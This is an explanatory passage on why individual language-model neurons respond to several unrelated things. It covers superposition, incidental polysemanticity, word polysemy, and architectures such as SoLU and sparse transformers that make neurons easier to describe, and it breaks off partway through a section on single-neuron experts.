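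At the best solution, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. If it helped one feature more than another, moving capacity from the second to the first would lower the loss. The exceptions are features that already have a full dimension and features that reduce the loss too little to get any capacity, which is why so many features in the toy models have a capacity of exactly 1 or 0.

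Rare features tend to share a dimension because each gains more from the first half of it than from the second. Common features gain more from the second half, so giving the whole dimension to one of them works better than splitting it between two.

Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. Their model has to calculate a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer squaring neurons than features. A feature shares capacity if its importance v satisfies

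2λ / (k − 1) < v < λ

Features share dimensions only if their importance falls within a certain range. A feature below the range is dropped, and one above it gets a full dimension. The upper limit, λ, depends on how much capacity is available. The lower limit falls as k, the kurtosis of the feature's values, rises, and k is high for a feature that is usually zero. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are then spread evenly around zero, k is 1.8/p. At p = 60%, k is 3 and the range is empty, so no features share. At p = 10%, the range runs from about 0.12λ to λ, and at p = 1%, it starts at about 0.01λ.

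The general pattern matches that of the copying model in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the boundaries differ. With six features and three neurons, a feature in this model gets its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others. In the copying model, a feature could be orders of magnitude more important than the rest and still share a dimension. We therefore can't use either model to predict what share of the neurons in, say, Pythia-70M should be polysemantic.

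### "Social security" in Pythia

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models, the Pythia family. They started with the many phrases that mean something different from their parts. "Social security" is two tokens, and a model that processed them separately would lose the phrase's meaning. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that early layers join tokens into such units. Because there are far more common phrases than neurons, phrases were a natural place to look for superposition.

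Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-word phrases, including "prime factors", "credit card" and "blood pressure". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short excerpts that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word. They then applied sparse probing, the method used to find the French neuron, to the activations at the last token. By varying how many neurons the probe could use, they tested how many it takes to detect a phrase.

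For every phrase, many single neurons could distinguish it almost perfectly from the other excerpts. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in the second layer of Pythia-70M fires on "prime factors", but also on a fragment of "International Covenant" and much else. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words that begin with "Schönhe", so anyone who read only that list would have mistaken it for a neuron that detects German.

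A combination of these neurons can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all fire on "social security" but mostly not on other phrases containing just one of the two words. Each also fires on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly, but the unrelated text that activates one neuron mostly doesn't activate the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 3, while another phrase gives one neuron 5 and the others 0. The other phrase has the higher activation on that one neuron, but its total is 5, compared with 9 for "social security". When the researchers summed the three neurons' actual activations, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

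Phrases suit this kind of code unusually well. Only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so two such phrases never cause the clashes that spoil the four-neuron code when two features are present at once. Phrases are also either present or absent, so the next layer only has to distinguish a high sum from a low one. Whether a passage is in French is often a matter of degree, built up from many small clues, so a weak signal for French could easily be mistaken for interference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this, together with the importance of knowing the language, may be why French seems to have its own neuron.

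### Large weights and negative biases

The weights of the early layers provide a second kind of evidence. In theory, any number of features can share two dimensions without error if exactly one is present at a time and its value is always 1. Gurnee and colleagues place the features' directions evenly around a circle. Each readout then needs long weight vectors to magnify the difference between its own feature and the nearest neighbour, and a negative bias to remove what the neighbour adds. With 5 features, the vectors have a length of 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, but with 100 features the length is about 22 and the bias about −506.

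Large input weights and strongly negative biases are therefore a possible sign of superposition. When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector, the early layers stood out in all seven Pythia models. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the circle describes how features share a vector like the residual stream, not how they share neurons. The researchers also acknowledge that something else could produce the same weights.

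### What a probe can and can't prove

A successful probe shows that some neurons carry information about a feature, which is an easy standard to meet. Averaged over all the features and models that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the best single neuron reached an F1 of 0.83 and the best eight reached about 0.90, while eight random neurons reached 0.76.

A probe that needs several neurons also doesn't prove superposition. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe would need all three, even if each were monosemantic. Or a model might represent "athlete" with separate neurons for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together, which would identify the "athlete" case but not the "soccer player" case. The neurons that respond to "social security" also fire on unrelated phrases,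 which is a better argument against both explanations there.

The choice of comparison text can make a neuron seem more selective than it is. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random text with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its firings were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the random text to affect the score.

Probes also can't show that the model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, but removing them one at a time barely affected the model's answers about those facts. The evidence for "social security" likewise comes from activations, so it doesn't show that any later layer adds the three neurons together.

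Neurons could also be polysemantic without being outnumbered by features, if the features lie along directions that don't match the neuron axes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons for each phrase with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, in four early layers of Pythia-1B. The neurons were better predictors, which makes it unlikely that the features are arbitrarily rotated relative to the neuron axes, but doesn't show that there are more features than neurons.

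Only a count could show conclusively that a layer has more features than neurons. A layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons, and the study tested 21 phrases. Gurnee and colleagues consider it obvious that the total number of features is larger, given how many names, phrases and facts even a small model handles. They may well be right, but a full count would need a method that finds features nobody specified in advance, which sparse autoencoders attempt to do. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

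## What else can make a neuron hard to describe?

A neuron that fires on several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Superposition would explain this behavior, but so would other mechanisms, some of which don't require a shortage of neurons. Superposition is a claim about how a whole layer stores its features, so nobody can establish it from one neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but different, and suggests that superposition may cause only some of the polysemantic neurons that researchers find.

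### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition with two conditions. The features' directions must overlap, meaning they aren't at right angles, and a single decoder must still be able to read each feature accurately. In the first section's example, rotating the two features makes both neurons polysemantic, but this isn't superposition because the directions stay at right angles.

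*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the same possibility for a whole layer with exactly as many features as neurons.

The activation function gives a network some reason to line its features up with its neurons, but certain calculations need a mixture. To work out the tone of "not bad", for example, a layer might multiply the tone of "bad" (x) by a number that is −1 after a negation and 1 otherwise (y). Neurons can't multiply two inputs directly, but they can use the identity

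x · y = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and approximate each square by adding up several ReLUs. Some of the neurons then read x + y and others read x − y. A researcher who varied tone and negation separately would find that every one of these neurons responds to both, although there are only two features and plenty of neurons. (This example is invented. One could also argue that x + y is the real feature, and that the researcher started with the wrong ones.)

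If features are only rotated relative to the neurons, some rotation of the layer's activations gives each feature its own axis, but this is impossible if there are more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with random mixtures of neurons is evidence against an arbitrary rotation in Pythia-1B's early layers, but it doesn't rule out more limited mixing of the "not bad" kind.

The size of a sparse autoencoder doesn't show how many features a group of neurons represents, because the researcher chooses that size. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with from 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons.

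According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and Gavves discuss rotation, redundancy caused by noise in training, and a shortage of neurons as competing explanations for polysemanticity, and adopt the shortage as a working hypothesis. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

### The training loss can favour an ambiguous neuron

Even if a network couldn't combine neurons at all, training could still make them polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model whose only neuron is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The model's prediction can depend only on whether the neuron is on, so its best prediction divides the probability evenly among the tokens that are still possible.

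Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the neuron fires only on A. A quarter of the time, the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and the loss is zero. The rest of the time, it splits its probability evenly among three tokens, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the neuron towards having two meanings.

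The result depends on the loss function. The last column below applies squared error to the same predictions:

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |

A model trained with squared error reaches the same loss whether a neuron has one meaning or two. Bricken and colleagues add that this training may even favor one meaning per neuron if some features matter more than others.

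The preference gets stronger when features are rare. In this setup, a neuron that fires on a share q of the tokens reduces the cross-entropy by

−q · ln(q) − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)

which is largest when q is one half. With 100 equally common features, a neuron that marks one of them saves 0.056, and a neuron that marks 50 of them saves 0.69. A single feature would have to be very common to deserve the neuron to itself.

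Several neurons in a layer can normally fire at once, but Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers had expected a model without superposition to predict text less well but have neurons that were easy to describe. This result helped convince them that the neurons would still be hard to describe.

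In superposition, the other neurons in the layer show which of its features made a neuron fire, whereas in the one-neuron model nothing does, and the difference between A and B is lost. The ordinary one-layer model keeps at least some of these differences, since an autoencoder could recover a feature for Arabic script from its 512 neurons although none of them is an Arabic neuron. So the loss argument alone doesn't explain the neurons of ordinary models, but it does show that forbidding combinations of neurons isn't enough to make each neuron easy to describe.

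### Two features can share a neuron by chance

In both superposition and the one-neuron example, features share a neuron because there are fewer neurons than features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the network's random starting weights and doesn't help the network.

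Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a model that copies n features through m neurons, where m is at least n. Training includes a penalty on the size of the activations. At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Let W be the list of one feature's weights and |W| its length. Ignoring the other features, two forces then act on each weight w in the list (taking w as positive):

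- an upward push of (1 − |W|²) · w, because representing the feature lowers the error;
- a downward push of λ, the strength of the penalty.

The upward push on each weight is proportional to its size, while the downward push is the same for all weights. Weights above λ / (1 − |W|²) therefore grow and the others shrink. As the small weights disappear, |W| gets closer to 1, which raises the threshold and eliminates larger weights too. In the end, the feature has a single neuron, usually the one where its weight happened to be largest at the start.

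Two features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so about n²/2m pairs should collide. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If they are the same, the features interfere, and at least one of them has to give up the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron's value positive and the other makes it negative, and a ReLU at the output can tell them apart. Nothing then pushes the features apart, and they keep sharing. Signs are opposite half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

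n² / 4m

For 256 features, this formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a model with 256 neurons and 4 in a model with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models of these sizes and several in between, and the results fit the formula well. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of polysemantic ones, so a model with 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons for the formula to predict fewer than one.

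This shows that chance can produce polysemantic neurons, but the model is very different from a language model. Every training example contained exactly one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes occurred together, training would tend to separate them. Sharing by opposite signs also requires neurons that can take large negative values, which ReLU and GELU neurons can't. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features could also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context. They acknowledge that this kind of penalty on activations is uncommon in practice, but they later found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

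Other evidence also suggests that low loss doesn't always require polysemantic neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made toy models more monosemantic without increasing their loss by changing which of several solutions training reached.

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes an experiment to run on a real neuron. The experimenter would duplicate the neuron, halve the output weights of both copies so that the layer's output stays the same, add a little noise to their input weights, and train for a few more steps. If the neuron's features shared it by accident, each copy might take over one of them. The authors hadn't tried this, and splitting this way wouldn't prove that the sharing was accidental, because a neuron that was overloaded for lack of space might also split once duplicated.

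### The same odd pairs in two models

If random starting weights decide which features share a neuron, models trained separately should produce different combinations. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for combinations that occur in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on several parts of every layer, and searched for pairs of features that met three conditions:

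- The two features' directions overlap, with a cosine above 0.4.
- Their written descriptions have little to do with each other, with a similarity below 0.2 according to a text-embedding model.
- A similar pair exists in the other model.

They found 459,229 such pairs. One recurring combination was places and data types in programming languages. They then used two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to look for a less obvious connection within each pair, such as a shared situation or a cause and its effect. At least one of the models found a plausible connection for only 27.7% of the pairs.

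Gong and colleagues conclude on a conference poster that superposition is "NOT random", and their paper presents the result as a direct challenge to accounts like that of Lecomte and colleagues. The result does count against the idea that chance alone determines which features overlap. The two models differ in size, training data and starting weights, and mainly have in common that both learned from large amounts of English text.

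Many pairs could meet all three conditions by accident, because an autoencoder with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible pairs and the third condition accepts loose matches (a similarity of 0.5). The result is hard to judge without knowing how many matches remain after shuffling the pairs in one of the models. The study also measured overlap between autoencoder directions. Two directions with a cosine of 0.4 probably share some neurons, but that doesn't show that a neuron in each model fires on both features.

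The superposition hypothesis is consistent with finding the same combinations of features in more than one model. In toy models, which features overlap depends on how often they occur together, so two models trained on similar text should develop some of the same combinations. Chance could still affect which neuron responds to a combination, and it could explain why some combinations appear in only one model.

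### One word with several meanings

A neuron that fires on "bank" in articles about loans and in articles about rivers may look polysemantic, yet "the word 'bank'" describes it perfectly. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often neurons respond to the word itself in this way. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings, from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared the activations of MLP neurons at the chosen word for four kinds of sentence pair. The words in this table are illustrations:

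| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same word** | "plant" (factory) in both | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (greenery) |
| **Different words** | "plant" and "factory" | "plant" and "violin" |

Two uses of the same word with different meanings, such as the two meanings of "plant", activated more of the same neurons than two different words with the same meaning, such as "plant" and "factory". This suggests that the neurons did not respond mainly to meaning. The result held in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and included GPT-2 small, BERT and three Pythia models. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine between activations was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

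Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of the effect as a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

R is zero if sharing a word and sharing a meaning matter equally, and positive if the word matters more. In GPT-2 small, it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. R is above zero in every layer of every model. Only 251 of the words had suitable synonyms, but a version of the measure that doesn't need synonyms gave similar results.

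Much of this probably comes from the input. A word has the same embedding whatever it means, and R is already 0.71 for GPT-2's embeddings, before any layer has processed them. R rises slightly in the first layer, then drops to 0.63 in the second. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the rise shows that the model amplifies the effect, but given the drop, it seems simpler to say that the model starts with identical vectors for both meanings and gradually separates them. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right. In "the bank of the river", the clue comes after "bank", so no neuron can use it when the model processes that word.

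To estimate how much apparent polysemanticity this explains, Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences and looked at the pairs of inputs that activated the same "polysemantic" neurons. In about 57% of these pairs, the two inputs were the same word with different meanings. They stress that this figure holds only for ambiguous words, which they had chosen to study.

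They also corrected the scores of neurons that reliably fire on a particular word. In GPT-2, this reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. The correction considers only the 50 neurons that best detect each word, so they call the result a lower bound. Still, about nine out of ten flagged neurons remained flagged. The two figures are compatible because a neuron can fire on both meanings of "bank" and also on many unrelated words.

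Their category of "sense-blind" neurons, which fire about equally for both meanings of a word, also includes neurons that fire on nearly everything. They apply the same label to an autoencoder feature in GPT-2 that is active on 47.5% of their inputs and doesn't distinguish the meanings of 232 words. A feature active on almost half of all inputs can't be detecting any particular word, though they say it encodes word form.

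They also tried ablation, using 53 words in GPT-2. Removing the neurons that distinguish one of a word's two meanings raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the neurons that distinguish the other meaning raised perplexity by only 0.55 on sentences with that other meaning. Removing random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32, so the results are noisy, and only the 2.62 increase clearly stands out.

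Splitting words into tokens could cause similar confusion. Haider and colleagues name it as another source of mixed meanings but don't test it. If the tokenizer splits "portrait" into "port" and "rait", a neuron for the token "port" would fire in text about harbours, wine and paintings. Someone looking at whole words would see three topics, even though the neuron responds to a single token. This should be easy to notice if the display marks token boundaries.

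### Concepts that people don't recognise

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the person reading its examples doesn't know the concept they share. For instance, a neuron's top examples might include "allegedly" in a crime report, "in theory" on a physics forum and "my brother swears" in a short story. In all three, the writer is passing on a claim without vouching for it, but a reader who misses this might list law, physics and family. English has no everyday word for this concept, though Turkish can mark it with a verb ending. A language model may use many distinctions that no human language marks.

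Gong and colleagues have some evidence that apparently unrelated features can be related in ways their descriptions miss. They took 3,800 of their strongly overlapping pairs and matched each with a pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. When asked which pair was more closely related, GPT-5-mini chose the strongly overlapping one 64.3% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

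People who look for hidden connections can also find ones that aren't real. Both models had judged Beethoven and frustration to be unrelated. Gong and colleagues suggest that the composer's deafness late in life connects them. That may be right, but a determined person could find a story to link almost any pair, so a proposed connection needs to predict something new.

One could test the neuron in the example on sentences about a subject that none of its top examples covers. If it responds to second-hand claims, it should fire on "This sauce supposedly keeps for a week" but not on "This sauce keeps for a week". A neuron that responds separately to law, physics and family would not be expected to fire on either. It is much harder to think of a new kind of text that should activate the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, which is a good reason to think that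 it is polysemantic.

Researchers can also compare a single broad description with a list of narrow ones on a random sample of text. The broad description is better if it covers firings that the list misses without covering much text on which the neuron doesn't fire. If neither does well, the neuron may be responding to something nobody has thought of, or its role may be clearer from its output. Failure to find a description is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has several meanings.

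The researcher's choice of categories can create the same problem. Haider and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. In a collection of film reviews classed as positive or negative, more than 60% of GPT-2's most active neurons were the same for both classes. Some of these neurons may well be polysemantic, but a neuron that responded only to film reviews in general would also count as polysemantic.

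Dependence on long context, as in the GPT-2 neuron that responds to repeated passages, is easier to test for. A researcher can take a text on which a neuron fires, remove more and more of the beginning, and record the activation at the same token each time. If the activation stays high with only the last 20 tokens left, a short excerpt is enough to explain it. If it collapses when the researcher removes a paragraph 300 tokens earlier, the neuron is responding to text that a short excerpt would leave out. Shortening the text also changes each token's position, so the researcher should repeat the test with the removed part replaced by unrelated text of the same length.

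## Can a model be built so that its neurons are easier to describe?

Researchers can test explanations for unclear neurons by changing the model's design. If neurons are hard to describe because several features share them, a design that makes sharing harder should produce clearer neurons. It should also make the model worse at predicting text if the sharing was useful. Several groups have tried this since 2022, and most got clearer neurons, but with some drawbacks.

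### SoLU

A GELU neuron's output depends only on its own weighted sum. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete. GELU is roughly z · sigmoid(1.7z), where the sigmoid is a smooth switch that runs from 0 to 1. SoLU replaces this switch with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If xᵢ is the weighted sum of neuron i, that neuron outputs

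xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The softmax values for a layer add up to 1, so a large value for one neuron leaves less for the others. These are the results for a layer of four neurons:

| Weighted sums | Softmax | SoLU output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

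The two 4s in (4, 1, 4, 1) almost eliminate the 1s. The pattern (4, 0, 0, 0), which uses one neuron, passes through nearly unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1), which uses all four, shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature spread over several neurons therefore comes out weaker than one with its own neuron, which creates an incentive during training to align features with neurons.

In blinded ratings, the share of neurons that judges found interpretable rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in SoLU models with 1 to 40 layers. With 240 neurons of each kind rated, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain was smaller there. They suggest that neurons in very large models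 may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a judge can't work out in two minutes.

### Why the extra normalisation step matters

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation step, LayerNorm, right after SoLU. With LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The ratings above come from models with this step, but the judges saw activations taken before it.

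LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation, so the overall size of the activations no longer matters. Suppose the weighted sums are (4, 4, 0, 0) for one token and (1, 1, 0, 0) for another. SoLU turns these into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which makes the second pattern look negligible. LayerNorm then turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). The softmax's divisor cancels out completely, so replacing SoLU with x · e^x would change the numbers that researchers look at but not the model's output.

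Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that features without their own neuron were carried by small activations, which LayerNorm then enlarged. One of them checked this on a neuron that seems to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. The researcher sorted about 1,000 examples, from before and after normalisation, by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" or "right". This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking not to be real.

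"Softmax Linear Units" calls its results the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged combinations of neurons, and recovered when an extra LayerNorm let them return. But the LayerNorm was originally added to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. That may account for some of the recovery, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models for neuron clarity, so competition through the softmax can't fully explain the improvement.

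### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

SoLU makes small activations smaller, but a later step can enlarge them again unless they are exactly zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model with 8,192 neurons per layer on TinyStories. At each token, the model keeps the eight highest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

To score the neurons, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the examples that activated it most. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new excerpts the neuron fired on. The neuron fired on ten of the 20, so guessing would give a score of about 0.5.

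| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Korznikov and colleagues also read the examples for 20 random neurons in the sparse model and found a specific concept for each. The concepts included planning verbs ("plan", "brainstorm"), loud sounds, and the moral at the end of a story.

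The sparse model has eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model that predicts text equally well, so a model can have clear neurons without losing accuracy if it can have more of them. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from a grid of 35 models that a model must be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when its active neurons are cut from 64 to eight.

However, adding neurons is not enough on its own. The ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 0.667. This counts against the simplest version of the shortage explanation, that neurons are unclear only because there are too few of them. Perhaps even 8,192 neurons are too few for the features in children's stories, or perhaps ordinary training spreads features over several neurons whenever the design allows it, even when there are enough neurons.

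The clear neurons can also be reconciled with the earlier finding that neurons stay polysemantic when only one in a layer can be active. Eight neurons chosen from 8,192 can form about 5 × 10²⁶ different sets, so each neuron can represent one feature while the other seven represent the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues then created a shortage on purpose. They took one layer of the sparse model and trained an ordinary layer with only 1,024 neurons to reproduce its output. When a given sparse neuron fired, about 20 neurons accounted for 80% of the ordinary layer's average activity. In the other direction, it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of what was active when a given ordinary neuron fired. One ordinary neuron combined four sparse ones with unrelated roles:

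- predicting body parts after "own"
- predicting verbs after "they"
- predicting "again" or "in" after "together"
- predicting expressions of time after "upon"

The ordinary neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. This setup is more realistic than the toy models because the features came from training on text, not the researchers. It shows that compressing many clear neurons into fewer produces polysemantic ones.

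The figure of 150 is probably too high, though. Eight sparse neurons are active at every token, so an ordinary neuron that tracked just one of them would also be counted as tracking any others that tend to be active at the same time. The experiment also doesn't show that a model trained in the usual way starts from anything like those clear neurons.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

A neuron in GPT-2 small reads from all 768 coordinates of the residual stream and writes to all of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited these connections instead of the activations. They trained models on Python code, and in the sparsest of these models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

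After each training step, the training method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The model starts with all its weights, and the number kept falls steadily over the first half of training. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The method also keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, so that fewer neurons go permanently silent. Separately, it sets three-quarters of the activations to zero.

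One of their circuits closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must also close with one, and likewise for single quotes. Gao and colleagues found two neurons in the first MLP block that handle this:

- One is positive on both kinds of opening quote, so it marks where a string begins.
- The other is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so it marks which kind it is.

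An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it makes the matching quote a more likely prediction. The circuit needs only nine connections. The two neurons and the parts of the head involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could examine them all.

To compare circuit sizes, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks like this one. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The circuits in their models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

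Researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Some units still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may need to be much wider, or that a little superposition among small groups of units may be useful. Other units carried information in the size of their activation. One unit in the bracket circuit takes three distinct values, one for text outside a list, one for a flat list and one for a nested list, so a description of only when it fires would miss some of the information it carries.

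These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this a "terrible cost", accepted because zero weights guarantee that a unit has few connections. Much of the extra compute is due to graphics processors, which handle scattered nonzero weights badly, and to training methods that Gao and colleagues expect to improve, so it does not measure how much ordinary models gain from superposition.

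They also have preliminary evidence that ordinary models contain similar features. They trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, along with linear maps that translate between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's "quote type" unit from double to single and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The ordinary model therefore seems to represent the quote type too, but in a direction that involves many of its coordinates.

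### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

A unit's role in a small circuit may differ from its role in the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But one unit that detected questions inside a circuit did not detect them in the full model. Drori also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit used about 30 units, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

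Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori used only sentences with one male and one female name to search for circuits, so a circuit could get the answer from either name. Many of the circuits used the second name and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

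Drori attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training itself. Drori also set unused units to zero, which may have made the problem worse, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. A description based on a circuit still needs a separate check on the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether and tried to describe single weights. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs that might pick out those tokens. To test a program, they put the weight back only where the program applied:

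recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss) / (increase in loss without the weight)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only on numbers reduces that increase to 0.0001. Restoring it on numbers then recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere except on numbers also recovers much of the effect, the description "numbers" is too narrow. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of all tokens.

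| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are zero. The gap is large partly because a neuron in Pythia-70M has 512 input weights, so removing one usually has almost no effect to describe. The programs also failed to describe the effects of most nonzero weights in the sparse models, partly because they looked only at nearby tokens and could not express an idea such as "refers to a person".

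The successes show how a neuron can be understood beyond its top examples. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron for verbs of speech, in which some weights raise the activation on those verbs and others lower it on verbs of thinking. In an ordinary model, hundreds of small weights would contribute to the same activation. This suggests another reason ordinary neurons are hard to understand. Even when a neuron has a clear label, there may be no short description of how its weights produce its activation.

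### One neuron per expert

Many large models already leave most of their neurons unused at each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of several separate networks, called experts, and a small "router" picks a few of them for each token. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron and removed its activation function. If z is the input to the layer, the output is

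Σ gᵢ · (w_in,i · z) · w_out,i

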